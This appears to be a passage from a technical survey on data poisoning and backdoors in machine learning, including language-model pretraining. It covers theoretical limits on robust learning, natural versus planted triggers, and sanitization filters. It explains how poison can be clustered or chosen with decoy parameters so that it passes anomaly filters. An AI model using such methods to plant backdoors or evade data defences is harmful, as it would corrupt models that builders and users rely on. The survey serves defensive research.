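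The two procedures produce models with nearly the same probabilities. Bogdanov and colleagues measure the difference by total variation, the largest gap between the probabilities that the two procedures give to any property of the model, including its exact weights. This gap shrinks roughly in proportion to √(m/n).

Honest networks of this kind also contain pairs of different inputs with nearly equal outputs, but under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody without the secret can find such pairs in reasonable time. The malicious model is dangerous because the attacker knows z, and no comparison between models can reveal this knowledge.

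*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) describes backdoors that a trainer can plant by controlling only the random numbers used in training. Checking that the trainer followed the agreed algorithm may therefore not be enough. Someone who only contributes data cannot mount this attack, because they don't control those random numbers.

### Clean runs also differ

A learner under attack has θ̂ but not θ_c, so it cannot compute any of these measures. At best it can prove a limit on them. Researchers can train both models, but training normally starts from random parameters and takes the data in random order. Two runs on the same clean data therefore give different models, and θ_c is one draw from many possible clean models.

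van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, measured how much these models differ. They took language models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, and added nine training runs to the one that already existed for each size. Accuracy on multiple-choice tests was much the same across seeds, except in two runs of the largest model whose training loss had suddenly spiked.

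The individual answers were less consistent. By the end of training, agreement measured by Cohen's κ was about 0.5. Cohen's κ is (a − c)/(1 − c), where a is the share of identical answers and c is the share expected by chance. If each question has four options and the models choose each option equally often, a κ of 0.5 means that two clean models give the same answer 62.5% of the time. A learner who required the same answer to every question would reject most models retrained on the same clean data.

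Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to compare the next-token probabilities of some of these models. KL divergence is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. The models first became more alike as they learned how common each token is. They then quickly became less alike between about 256 and 2,000 training steps, as they started to use context, even though their loss kept falling. Larger models slowly became more alike again, while the smallest ended up about as far apart as they had begun.

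The final differences were greatest for rare tokens, on which the trained models disagreed more than untrained ones. Triggers are usually rare as well, so clean models may vary most in just the places where a learner would look for a backdoor. (Fehlauer and colleagues sorted their results by the token that the model had to predict, and a trigger is part of the text before it, so this is only a guess.)

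Small changes in test scores are also hard to interpret. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), three runs of the same setup had average scores of 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5, a standard deviation of about 0.25 points. The difference between two single runs therefore has a standard deviation of about 0.36, so one poisoned model scoring 0.3 points below one clean model would be no evidence of damage.

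The paper tested whether a short first stage of training on an artificial language improves a model. The gain in the average score was stable across seeds, but the effect on a grammar test ranged from −0.3 to +0.9. *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining* (2026) studied the same kind of training in several languages and found that, in some setups, some of three identical runs improved while others got worse. The effects of poison can be just as unstable, as the credential-leaking experiment showed.

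One remedy is to match the runs by giving them the same settings, the same starting parameters and, as far as possible, the same data order. The other is to train many models on each dataset and compare the two groups. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) develops the second approach by treating training as drawing a model at random from a distribution that depends on the dataset. One can then study how a change in the data affects the mean of some output, its variance or the whole distribution.

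Comparing average predictions can give a different answer from comparing their distributions. In a small regression task, the sample whose removal changed the average prediction most was not the one whose removal changed the distribution most. Removing another sample changed the average only modestly but made the predictions vary far more from run to run. Similarly, poison that ruins one training run in twenty might hardly change the average result.

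Research on machine unlearning, which tries to remove the influence of particular samples from a trained model, has produced a formal version of this idea. According to *Are we making progress in unlearning?* (2024), unlearning succeeds when its output is nearly indistinguishable from a model retrained without those samples. In the usual definition, for every set S of possible models,

Pr[unlearned model in S] ≤ e^κ × Pr[retrained model in S] + δ

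and the same holds with the two models exchanged. Here κ and δ are small numbers, and κ has nothing to do with Cohen's. *Position* (2026), a paper on how researchers use the term "unlearning", notes that the comparison can be between behaviours instead of parameters. A learner who knew which samples were poisoned could use either version as its goal.

A poisoned model could be counted as close to a clean one if the two differ no more than two clean models trained with different seeds do. This test is reasonable for availability attacks, where the harm is a general loss of quality. It is too lenient for other attacks, because they change answers the attacker chose instead of the haphazard set that a new seed changes. If every poisoned run mislabels the same chosen photograph, the attack has succeeded, even if the difference is small compared with the ordinary variation between seeds.

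### How far a little poison moves the model

For a small amount of poison, calculus gives an estimate of the distance between the two models. In this calculation and the one for language models below, ε is the poisoned share of the whole training set. Training minimises

F(θ) = (1 − ε)L_c(θ) + εL_p(θ)

where L_c and L_p are the average losses on the clean and the poisoned samples. The clean model minimises L_c, so the gradient of L_c is zero at θ_c. Let H be the curvature matrix of L_c at that point, made up of its second derivatives. Let g be the gradient of L_p minus the gradient of L_c, also at θ_c. Close to θ_c,

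∇F(θ) ≈ H(θ − θ_c) + εg

The poisoned model is where this gradient is zero, so

θ̂ − θ_c ≈ −εH⁻¹g

The excess loss behaves differently. The clean loss is flat at its minimum, so a small move away from it has no first-order effect. If the test loss has the same minimum and curvature as L_c, what remains is

R(θ̂) − R(θ_c) ≈ ½(θ̂ − θ_c)ᵀH(θ̂ − θ_c) ≈ ½ε²gᵀH⁻¹g

For example, suppose a model has one parameter, a clean loss of θ²/2 and a poison loss of (θ − 10)²/2. The clean model is θ_c = 0, with H = 1 and g = −10. The shift is therefore 10ε and the excess loss is (10ε)²/2 = 50ε², both exact because the losses are quadratic. Doubling the poison from 3% to 6% doubles the shift from 0.3 to 0.6 and quadruples the excess loss from 0.045 to 0.18.

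As the share of poison falls, the excess loss shrinks much faster than the shift. With 0.1% poison, the parameter moves by 0.01, but the excess loss is only 0.00005. Individual predictions change roughly in proportion to the shift, so at small budgets the average loss is the least sensitive sign of an attack. Souly and colleagues backdoored their largest model with 0.00016% poison, which would raise the loss in the toy example by about one ten-billionth.

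Curvature determines how much movement a given excess loss allows. Moving a distance d in a direction with curvature h raises the loss by ½hd². An excess loss of 0.005 therefore allows a move of 0.1 when h = 1 and a move of 1 when h = 0.01. When h = 0, it allows a move of any size. In a linear model, a direction in which the clean data have no component has zero curvature, apart from any due to regularisation, which is why an attacker can put a backdoor there without raising the clean loss. The formula for the shift also fails in such directions, because H has no inverse.

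Statisticians call this calculation an influence function. It estimates how a model would change if one training sample counted for slightly more or less (*Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*, 2025). Removing a sample with loss gradient ∇ℓ from n samples shifts the parameters by about H⁻¹∇ℓ/n. A learner could use this to estimate the clean model without retraining, but would first have to decide which samples to remove.

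*Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) reports that, for neural networks, practical estimates can measure something other than the effect of retraining. Mlodozeniec and colleagues showed that influence functions can still approximate the result of differentiating through a long training run, which may help explain why they are often useful.

### Damage in language-model pretraining

In experiments by Halder and colleagues, the damage to language models did not follow this square law. They pretrained models of 135 million to 1.3 billion parameters on web text with varying shares of poison. Each poisoned model had a clean counterpart with the same architecture, number of training tokens and training schedule. The poisoned samples were chats in which a fixed trigger came before either gibberish or French.

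These are backdoor samples, but Halder and colleagues were not measuring whether the backdoor worked. They measured the relative rise in perplexity on clean text,

Δ(ε) = (perplexity of the poisoned model / perplexity of the clean model) − 1

and found that it was close to Cε^a, where a is not a whole number. Both C and a changed during training. At the end of the planned training budget, for gibberish poison, both were higher for larger models.

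The exponent a matters most when someone extrapolates to small amounts of poison. Suppose 1% poison raises perplexity by 1%. Then 0.01% poison raises it by 0.0001% if a = 2, by 0.001% if a = 1.5, and by 0.01% if a = 1.

Because the matched models trained on equal numbers of tokens, the poisoned ones saw slightly less clean text, which accounts for part of the difference. Halder and colleagues do not mention repeating the runs with other seeds, so it is unclear how much of the variation in a is due to chance.

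They proved that smooth problems cannot produce a fractional exponent. If the losses are analytic, meaning that a power series describes them exactly near the clean model, and the clean loss curves upward in every direction there, then θ̂ is an analytic function of ε. The excess loss is then analytic in ε too, so it contains only whole powers of ε. If the clean model also minimises the test loss, the term in ε vanishes and the leading term is ε², except in special cases where its coefficient is also zero.

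If the clean model does not quite minimise the test loss, for example because training stopped early, the linear term in ε remains. The sum of the linear and quadratic terms can look like a fractional power of ε over a limited range. Where the two terms are equal, the curve has a local exponent of 1.5. Halder and colleagues conclude that the linear term does not explain the exponents of their larger models. Runs over a wider range of ε would test that conclusion more directly.

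Their own explanation relies on heavy-tailed data, in which rare, extreme samples carry much of the useful information. Suppose a learner cuts every value off at a threshold τ. A low threshold throws away clean information, causing an error of about τ^(−β), while a high one lets each poisoned sample pull harder, causing an error of about ετ^γ. The exponents β and γ depend on the data and the attack. The two errors balance when τ is proportional to ε^(−1/(β+γ)), and the loss, which goes as the square of the error, is then proportional to ε^a with

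a = 2β/(β + γ)

For example, a is 1.5 if β = 3 and γ = 1. As β grows, extreme samples matter less and a approaches 2 again.

Halder and colleagues worked this out fully for a form of linear regression with clean data whose tails fall off as t^(−q). With plenty of data for every parameter, the exponent is 2 − 2/q. With only a few samples per parameter, it is q/(q + 2), because a single poisoned sample can take over a parameter. The number of parameters this happens to depends on ε. For q = 2, the exponents are 1 and 0.5, and simulations matched both.

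The extension of this result from regression to language models is a hypothesis. Language-model training has no explicit threshold, but Halder and colleagues argue that stopping after a limited time has a similar effect, because training learns directions of high curvature quickly and barely learns the flat ones. This gives a fractional exponent only if very flat directions are common enough. They found signs of this in one model with 168 million parameters.

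The argument also relies on a quadratic approximation of the loss near a late point in training, and on the assumption that training lasts about as long as the competing effects take to balance. Halder and colleagues say that several of their assumptions still need experimental support and that the mechanism is only plausible. They also warn that the power law may not extend to arbitrarily small ε, so it is not a reliable way to predict the effect of a few hundred documents in a huge corpus.

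### Is the clean model the right target?

The clean model can have weaknesses that look just like ones an attacker planted. Khaddaj and colleagues found that adding a small tennis ball to a photograph can make an ordinary ImageNet classifier label the photograph "tennis ball", although nobody had tampered with the training data. They also cite a finding that adding antlers to pictures makes CIFAR-10 classifiers more likely to answer "deer". An attacker can exploit these natural backdoors, and they would remain even if the learner recovered the clean model exactly.

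They then planted a backdoor that looked natural by pasting hats onto some cat photographs in ImageNet and keeping the correct labels. Adding a hat to other photographs then pushed the model towards "cat". They conclude that, without assumptions about the data or the attack, nobody can distinguish a planted trigger from a feature already in the data.

Clean data can also be wrong. Suppose the sensor from the earlier example reads too high, so that its 100 clean readings average 10 when the true value is 9. An attacker who adds ten readings of −1 brings the mean to 990/110 = 9. The poisoned model has moved away from the clean one, but it now matches the true value. A test on fresh readings from the same sensor would still show a higher error for the poisoned model, because those readings are also too high.

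Measuring attacks against the clean model is still useful because it separates the attacker's effect from problems that were already there, and because a researcher can train the clean model without knowing the truth. Correcting the sensor is a separate task that needs other evidence, such as readings from a second instrument. A learner who wants an accurate or fair model has to do both, since proving that a model is close to the clean one doesn't show how good the clean one is.

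On the open web, it can be unclear which data are clean. Clean data are defined as what the training set would have contained without the attacker. That definition works if one person buys expired domains and replaces the images. It is much harder to apply when thousands of companies, campaigners and governments publish text to influence readers, and some of them also hope to influence language models. Two learners might reasonably disagree about which of these texts are poison, and they would then be aiming at different clean models.

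## Limits on how close any learner can stay

Even when everyone agrees on what counts as a clean sample, a learner may not have enough information to recover the clean model. Two different clean datasets, each with its own poison, can produce exactly the same training set. A learner that sees only that set will train the same model in both cases, so it cannot match both clean models if those models differ.

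### Two worlds with the same data

Suppose an attacker contributed 300 of a mail filter's 10,000 training messages. The 9,700 clean messages include 300 copies of one newsletter. In one case, the newsletter is legitimate, and the attacker has added 300 copies labelled as spam. In the other, it is spam, and the attacker has added 300 copies labelled as legitimate. In both cases, the learner sees 300 copies with each label and the same 9,400 other messages.

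The clean model would label the newsletter correctly in either world, but the learner's model must mislabel it in one of them, where it misclassifies 300/9,700, or about 3.1%, of ordinary mail.

In general, let β be the poisoned share of the whole training set and p the probability of the disputed input in clean data. The two labels are equally common when β = (1 − β)p, so the error that the learner cannot rule out is

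p = β/(1 − β)

This equals ε, the poison budget as a fraction of the clean data. A faster computer would not help the learner. More data would not help either, because the copies with each label increase together.

*Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors* (Kearns and Li, 1993) proved this limit for a setting in which each sample is malicious with probability β, independently of the others. A learner can get its error below α only if β is below α/(1 + α). The learner in this setting can ask for positive and negative examples separately, so the proof applies the same idea to two disputed inputs instead of one. The proof needs only a pair of candidate rules that disagree on some inputs and agree on others, and practically every useful class of models contains such a pair.

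A learner also needs many samples when the poisoned share is just below the limit. *Sample efficient strategies for learning in the presence of noise* shows that if the share is Δ below the limit, the learner needs at least on the order of α/Δ² samples, ignoring logarithmic factors. For α = 10%, reducing Δ from 0.01 to 0.001 raises α/Δ² from 1,000 to 100,000.

The learner can halve the damage by flipping a coin to classify the newsletter each time it arrives. The model is then wrong about the newsletter half the time in both worlds, and its average error over all mail is about 1.5%.

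A small trusted sample can do even better. If the learner has 100 messages with reliable labels, there is a 96% chance that at least one is the newsletter, which gives the learner its correct label. But the attacker could instead dispute the labels of 300 different messages that each appear once in the clean data. The trusted sample would then give the correct labels for only about three of them.

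An attacker who replaces samples can do twice as much harm. If the newsletter makes up 600 of 10,000 clean messages, replacing 300 of them with oppositely labelled copies again leaves 300 with each label. A model that always gives the newsletter the same label may then have an error of 2β, or 6%, while one that chooses the label by coin flip has an error of β, or 3%.

For more than two decades, nobody knew whether randomised predictions could always get close to β. *Efficient Robust Learning at the Information-Theoretic Limit* (Klivans, Tikhonov and colleagues, 2026) describes Blanc's 2026 proof that they can if the learner also has clean, unlabelled inputs. The method calculates, for every candidate rule, how much of the data an attacker must have changed if that rule were true. It then looks for predictions whose error relative to each rule is no larger than the amount calculated for that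 rule. In the newsletter example, both rules imply 300 changes, and the coin flip stays within both limits.

### When the attacker knows the test input

The limits above concern the average error on random inputs, so an attacker has to divide its budget among all the inputs it wants to affect. An attacker that knows the test input can use its whole budget on that input.

Suppose there are 10,000 training samples and the attacker may replace 100 of them (β = 1%). Half of the samples are copies of one common input. The other half are spread evenly over 100 rare inputs whose labels are unrelated, so each rare input appears about 50 times. An attacker with no particular target can create a tie on four rare inputs by relabelling half the copies of each, so the learner cannot tell which label is correct for 2% of test inputs.

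If the target is a rare input and the attacker knows which one, the attacker can relabel every copy of it in the training data. A learner that trusts the labels will then always be wrong on the target, and one that ignores them can only guess. Averaged over the possible true labels, the learner is wrong on at least half of the rare targets, or a quarter of all test inputs. The attacker needs a different poisoned dataset for each target, so no single dataset causes all these errors.

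*On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues, 2022) uses a construction like this to prove a general limit. The limit depends on the VC dimension of the class of rules, written d, which is the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. Linear classifiers in the plane have a VC dimension of 3, because a straight line can separate three points (not in a row) in all eight ways, but no set of four points allows all sixteen. With m features, the VC dimension of linear classifiers is m + 1. Richer classes can treat more inputs independently, and each such input is another possible target.

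The theorem assumes that some rule in the class is always right. If the attacker replaces a share β of the samples and knows the target, the best error that a learner can guarantee is proportional to βd. The appendix shows that, for some distribution of clean data, every learner has an error of at least βd/32 or 1%, whichever is smaller. It also gives a learner whose error never exceeds 42βd on any distribution that a rule in the class fits perfectly. This learner splits the data into groups, trains a model on each and takes a vote, so poison can reach at most about a sixth of the models.

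With β = 0.1% and d = 10, these bounds are 0.03% and 42%. The theorem shows how the danger grows with the budget and the class of rules, but it's little help in predicting a particular system's error.

Targeted attacks do even more harm when no rule is perfect. Suppose a learner sees 10,000 tosses of a fair coin and must predict one more. No learner can be right more than half the time. But an attacker who knows the answer and may change 100 tosses can usually give the wrong side a majority, because the number of heads is within 100 of 5,000 about 95% of the time. A learner who predicts the majority side will be wrong more than 95% of the time. Hanneke and colleagues proved that for any deterministic learner, there is a distribution on which an attacker can force about twice as many errors as the best rule makes.

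*Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues, 2025) showed that randomness solves much of this problem. Suppose the learner predicts heads with a probability that rises steadily from 0 to 1 as the observed share of heads goes from ½ − w to ½ + w. With plenty of data and no poison, this rule adds at most w/4 to the error. An attacker who changes a share β of the tosses can shift the probability of predicting heads by at most β/(2w). The sum of these two bounds is smallest at w = √(2β). For β = 1%, the extra error is then at most about 7 percentage points, compared with more than 45 for the majority rule.

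No learner can avoid an extra error of order √β. To do well on clean data, a learner must switch from mostly predicting tails to mostly predicting heads within a narrow range of coin biases, and somewhere in that range a small amount of poison noticeably changes its predictions. For a class with VC dimension d, the best guarantee is of order √(dβ), up to logarithmic factors. Chornomaz and colleagues also proved that a learner can achieve this guarantee even if the attacker sees its random bits in advance, and that collecting more data does not remove the extra error.

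### Most training sets are near a bad one

Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, proved a limit that does not depend on the class of rules. Suppose a deterministic learner would misclassify a certain input after training on a share r of all possible clean training sets of n samples. An attacker who sees the actual training set can raise the probability of this mistake from r to at least 1 − γ by replacing no more than

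√(n ln(1/(rγ)))

samples, all with correctly labelled ones. For a dataset the size of CIFAR-10 (n = 50,000), with r and γ both 1%, that is 679 samples, or 1.4%. For an input that only one clean training set in a million gets wrong, it is 960.

A training set is bad here if it leads to the mistake. The attacker replaces samples to turn the actual training set into a nearby bad one. When samples are independent, at most a share e^(−b²/n)/r of training sets are more than b replacements away from a bad one, a phenomenon called concentration of measure. Setting that share equal to γ and solving for b gives the formula.

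The bad set is itself a possible clean dataset, so every replacement is a sample that could have occurred naturally. A filter that examines samples one at a time therefore has no basis for rejecting the replacements, although together they may look unusual. The same proof works for any other bad property of the trained model, such as a high overall error.

A learner that trains with a secret random seed is not deterministic, so this attacker can't tell exactly which training sets are bad. The attacker could still aim for a training set that produces a bad model with most seeds, if such sets are not too rare. The 2018 proof shows that a suitable set of replacements exists but gives no practical way to find it. *Computational Concentration of Measure* (2019) presents versions of such attacks that run in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's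 size.

### Backdoors as natural features

Khaddaj and colleagues' argument about cats with pasted hats also involves two worlds with the same data. In one, the photographed cats really wore hats, and the clean model itself associates hats with cats. In the other, an attacker pasted the hats onto the photographs. A detector that receives the same images and labels in both worlds must give the same answer in both, so it either raises a false alarm in the first or misses the attack in the second.

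Khaddaj and colleagues support this with examples rather than a theorem. In classical statistics, a learner can often assume that clean data follow a known pattern, such as a bell curve, and look for departures from it. Nobody has a comparable description of natural photographs. Every backdoor defence must therefore assume something else about the data or the attack, and Khaddaj and colleagues list four common assumptions.

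| Assumption | When it fails |
|---|---|
| Poisoned and clean samples form separate groups inside the network | The attacker designs poison that blends in |
| The trigger is small or has a simple shape | The trigger is a natural object, such as a hat |
| Poisoned samples do not help the model on clean inputs | The attack is clean-label |
| Every feature that the model needs appears in more samples than the attacker can poison | Useful features are rare, as they often are in real data |

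They propose a fifth, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. A feature is strong if adding one training sample that has it greatly changes the model's output on other inputs that have it. If some natural feature were stronger than the trigger, an attacker could use that feature instead, and a defence would have no reason to remove the trigger first.

They proved that, under this assumption and another about how well a linear formula predicts each training sample's effect, the poisoned samples are the unique solution to an optimisation problem. To measure the effects, they trained 100,000 small networks on random halves of CIFAR-10. They then used an approximate search, because solving the problem exactly is impractical. In all eight attacks they tried, removing the highest-scoring samples brought accuracy on triggered images to within one point of accuracy on clean images.

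In one of these tests the assumption failed at first. The attack had poisoned 5% of the data, and half of those samples were enough to install the backdoor fully. Adding another poisoned sample had no effect, so the measured strength was close to zero. Training the networks on 30% of the data instead of 50% fixed this, but a learner would have to know that the change was needed.

Other replies use different assumptions. *EX-RAY* (2021) assumes that a natural trigger for a class shares features with that class and that a planted one does not. *RPP* (2026) guarantees detection under certain conditions, including one on how random noise affects the model's output on triggered inputs. It estimates a key threshold from a calibration set. *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* (2025) guarantees finding most poisoned samples if its scores separate them from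 clean ones, but does not guarantee that the model will be safe after further training.

A trusted sample helps only if it contains evidence about the trigger. Trusted photographs of dogs in hats would show that a hat does not indicate a cat, but ordinary trusted text will almost never include an attacker's nonsense phrase. A learner may still be able to remove a backdoor without detecting it, as a later section discusses.

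### Limits of computation and of particular algorithms

A learner with unlimited time could try every rule in a class and keep the one that disagrees with the fewest training samples. If the attacker replaced a share β of the samples and the true rule is in the class, the true rule disagrees with at most a share β of the training samples, so the chosen rule does too. But the chosen rule's disagreements might all be with clean samples, and it might also be wrong on the samples that the attacker removed. Its error can therefore reach 2β, plus a small amount due to chance.

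This search can be extremely slow. Even for linear classifiers it is NP-hard, so in the worst case the running time of every known algorithm grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the problem. Kearns and Li found a similar obstacle for rules that require several conditions to hold at once. Learning such rules in a reasonable time, while tolerating close to the largest possible share of poisoned data, is at least as hard as improving on the best known approximation for set cover, a classic optimisation problem.

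Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?*, compared an attacker who replaces a random share β of the samples with one who chooses which samples to replace. With unlimited time, a learner can keep its error within a constant multiple of β against either attacker. The two are also essentially equivalent for an efficient learner that has to succeed on every distribution of inputs.

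The result is very different when the learner only has to handle one known distribution. Blanc and colleagues assumed that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and much of cryptography relies on them. For any number k, however large, they constructed a class of rules that an efficient learner can learn accurately when the first attacker controls some share β of the samples. When the second attacker controls a share of β/k, no efficient learner can reach even 51% accuracy on the same class. The data still contain enough information, but extracting it would take too long. They built these classes for the proof, so ordinary learning tasks may not behave this way.

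Klivans and colleagues give a more encouraging result for simpler rules. Their algorithm gets within α of the optimal error β in polynomial time for linear classifiers on data with a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution, among other cases. It needs a clean reference sample of unlabelled inputs, so this guarantee also depends on some trusted data. With m features, its running time grows roughly as m^(1/α²). For α = 0.1 that is m^100, ignoring logarithmic factors, so the algorithm is far from practical.

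In other cases the learner has enough information and computing power but uses a poor algorithm. One extreme reading is enough to ruin an ordinary mean, although robust averages come close to the theoretical limits, as a later section explains. Peinemann and colleagues proved that one poisoned sample can put a backdoor in a linear classifier, but their proof applies to a particular way of training. A learner could stop the version of the attack that uses an otherwise unused pixel by ignoring any feature seen in only one sample.

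### What applies to large models

The limit that Kearns and Li proved also applies to large models, but at realistic poisoning budgets the average error it makes unavoidable is very small. For the largest model that Souly and colleagues backdoored, where 0.00016% of the training data was poisoned, that error is about 0.00016%. Its small size hardly matters to an attacker who wants a backdoor, because ordinary inputs almost never contain the trigger, so a working backdoor barely raises the average error.

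The theorems that depend on VC dimension are much less useful for large models. At the same budget, the upper bound of 42βd is below 100% only if d is less than about 15,000. Language models have billions of parameters, and the VC dimension of neural networks generally grows with the number of parameters. The lower bound is still valid, but it applies to the worst possible distribution, which may be nothing like human text. The efficient algorithms of Klivans and colleagues cover linear classifiers, small decision trees and other simple classes, under strong assumptions about the inputs.

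The concentration result holds for models of any size if the training samples are independent and training is deterministic. Web documents copied from one another are not independent.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, October 2026) proves a limit on the attacker rather than the learner. An attacker might want a backdoor whose triggers work like digital signatures, so that nobody else can work out the rule that decides which inputs set it off. The paper shows that this is impossible if the rule affects training only through the labels of the poisoned samples, and those samples come from the same distribution as the inputs used to test the backdoor. For the backdoor to work, training on those samples must teach the model the rule. A defender with equally many labelled examples can run the same training procedure and learn it too, so a rule too hard for the defender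 to learn is also too hard for the attacker to install.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Both the attack and the defender's reconstruction improved as the number of samples grew when the rule depended on one secret position in the input. Both stayed at chance level when learning the rule was as hard as a standard cryptographic problem. This result does not apply to the malicious trainers described by Bogdanov and colleagues and in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, because those trainers control random choices made during training.

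The defender still has to get the labelled examples, including some with working triggers, and the theorem doesn't show how to find the first triggered example. Such examples might come from deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave or from investigating an attack that has already happened.

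## Filtering the data before training

If a learner could find the poisoned samples and delete them, training on the rest would give the clean model. Researchers call this defence sanitization. No filter can catch every poisoned sample, since some could just as well have been clean ones, but a filter is still useful if the poison it misses does little harm.

### How a filter works

Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, describe the procedure in four steps:

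1. Fit an anomaly detector to the whole training set, including any poison. It gives every sample a score, and a higher score means a more unusual sample.
2. Set a threshold for each class so that a fixed share of its samples, such as 5%, score above it.
3. Discard those samples.
4. Train on the rest.

The feasible set consists of every possible sample that would score below the threshold. An attacker who stays inside it loses no poison to the filter. The five filters that Koh and colleagues tested differ only in the score:

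| Filter | Score of a sample |
|---|---|
| Centroid | distance to the average of its class (the centroid) |
| Slab | the same distance, measured only along the line through the two class centroids |
| Loss | loss under a model trained on all the data |
| Subspace | size of the part that lies outside the main directions of the data |
| Nearest neighbour | distance to the fifth-nearest sample |

The centroid and slab filters complement each other. Suppose two classes have centroids at (0, 0) and (10, 0). Samples of the first class at (0, 8) and (8, 0) are equally far from their centroid, but the slab score is zero for (0, 8) and high for (8, 0). The sample at (8, 0) is close to the other class's centroid and would mislead a classifier much more.

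### A bound that covers every attack

Testing a filter against known attacks can't rule out a better attack that nobody has thought of. Steinhardt and colleagues showed how to bound the harm that any availability attack can do, provided that the poison cannot change the feasible set F.

Their argument starts from the average loss on the n clean training samples, which should be close to the test loss. Losses are never negative, so adding the losses of the εn poisoned samples can only increase the total. Training then picks the model with the smallest total, which means that no other θ has a smaller one on the same data. For any given θ, the worst the attacker can do is to add εn copies of the feasible sample with the highest loss. The test loss of the poisoned model is therefore at most about

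U(θ) = (average loss of θ on the clean data) + ε × (largest loss of θ on any sample in F)

This bound holds for every θ, so the learner can look for the θ that makes it lowest. For example, suppose some θ has an average clean loss of 0.02, and no feasible sample has a loss above 2. With ε = 0.03, no attack can raise the test loss above about 0.02 + 0.03 × 2 = 0.08. Every misclassified sample has a hinge loss of at least 1, so the test error is also at most about 8%.

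To find a good θ, the algorithm repeats two steps:

1. Find the feasible sample with the highest loss under the current θ, and add it to a list.
2. Compute U(θ), keep the lowest value found so far, and change θ slightly to reduce U(θ).

After εn rounds, the list contains εn samples that all pass the filter, so an attacker could use it as the poisoned data. The loss from training on the clean data plus this list is a lower bound on the damage the worst attack can do, and the lowest U(θ) is an upper bound. For convex losses, the gap between the two provably shrinks as the number of rounds grows.

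The bound assumes that the training set is large enough, and the model regularised enough, for training loss to predict test loss. It also assumes that the filter keeps the clean samples the model needs and that the loss is convex, which excludes neural networks. Calculating the bound requires the clean data, so Steinhardt and colleagues recommend using it to compare filters on known datasets during design, not to guarantee the performance of a deployed model.

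### True and estimated centroids

Steinhardt and colleagues used a combined centroid and slab filter to protect support vector machines. In one set of experiments, the filter used the true centroids, which a real learner would not know. Even at ε = 0.3, no attack they tried raised the error above 4% on MNIST-1-7 (handwritten 1s and 7s) or on the photographs of dogs and fish. The upper bounds on the error were 7% and 10%, respectively.

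The same filter did much worse on IMDB, a collection of 25,000 film reviews that the model classifies as positive or negative. Poison with ε = 0.03 raised the error from 12% to 23%. The reviews have 89,527 features, one for each distinct word, and most words have little to do with the reviewer's opinion. The class centroids are close together compared with the spread of the reviews, so a wide range of poisoned points can pass the filter. The two classes of digits are much further apart.

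In other experiments, the filter had to estimate the centroids from the poisoned data. MNIST-1-7 was still safe at ε = 0.05 or less. At ε = 0.3, however, the attack raised the error from 1% to 40% on MNIST-1-7 and from 1% to 22% for the dog and fish classifier.

The budget matters because it limits how far the poison can move a class's estimated centroid. If the two classes are equally large and the attacker puts all the poison at one point in one class, then at ε = 0.3 the poison makes up 0.3/0.8 = 37.5% of that class, and the centroid moves 37.5% of the way towards it. At ε = 0.03, the centroid moves only 0.03/0.53 = 5.7% of the way. Moving one centroid also rotates the line between the two, and the slab filter measures distance only along that line. In the attack on MNIST-1-7, the line turned far enough for the poison to lie well beyond the other class's centroid and still pass. The attacker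 used the poison to change the rule for what counts as normal, as with the moving cutoff for sensor readings.

### Clusters and decoys

An attacker with a small budget can't move the centroids far, but Koh and colleagues showed that filters can fail even then. Their attacker had a budget of ε = 0.03 and knew the clean data, the test set and the training procedure. Each filter discarded 5% of every class, which would have removed all the poison if the poison had been spread evenly over the classes and had the highest scores.

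Each attack was run against the five filters separately and scored by the smallest increase in error it caused. On Enron, a set of 4,137 emails for training spam filters, about 124 poisoned emails raised the error from 3% to 24%. On IMDB the error rose from 12% to 29%.

The nearest-neighbour, subspace and loss filters are vulnerable to clusters of poison. Six copies of the same strange email each have five neighbours at distance zero, so the nearest-neighbour filter gives them the lowest possible score. With enough copies, their direction becomes one of the main directions of the data, and the subspace filter accepts them too. A model also reduces its total loss more by fitting a cluster than by fitting a single odd sample, so clustered poison is more likely to pass the loss filter.

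Poisoned samples can be just as effective when they are clustered together. Koh and colleagues proved that, for support vector machines and logistic regression, an attacker who can produce a model with many different poisoned samples can also produce it with copies of just two, one per class. This assumes a fixed feasible set in which the average of any two samples of a class is also feasible. With the hinge loss, a sample labelled +1 pulls θ in the direction of its input x while its loss is positive, so several such samples have the same combined pull as an equal number of copies of their average. The learner could delete duplicates, but the attacker could then add a little random noise to each copy.

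Clustering the poison doesn't get it past the centroid and slab filters. But the poison hardly changes these filters when ε is only 0.03, so the attacker can work out their feasible sets from the clean data and search for poison only inside those sets.

To get past the loss filter more reliably, the attacker uses what Koh and colleagues call decoy parameters, which play the same role as the target model in the steering attacks described earlier. The decoy has a high test error but a fairly low loss on the clean data. If the attack works, the model trained on all the data will be close to the decoy. The filter scores the samples with that model, so the attacker chooses poison with a low loss under the decoy. With this restriction, one of the attacks raised the error on Enron to at least 23.7% against every filter, whereas without it the error reached only 10.0% against the loss filter.

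A poisoned sample can do harm without having a high loss, because the loss filter measures how badly a sample fits after training, when the model has already adapted to the poison. In a support vector machine, for instance, a sample exactly on the margin has a loss of zero but can still affect where the boundary lies. Poisoned samples also don't have to be far from the clean ones, since many slightly unusual samples can move the boundary a long way if they all push it in the same direction.

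The centroid filter was still essential, because without it an attacker could change the model arbitrarily. Adding the slab filter reduced the error by a few more percentage points. The nearest-neighbour and subspace filters made no difference to the strongest attacks. The attack Koh and colleagues tried on images had much less effect. It raised the error on dogs and fish from 1% to 8% and hardly affected MNIST-1-7, which fits the earlier bounds.

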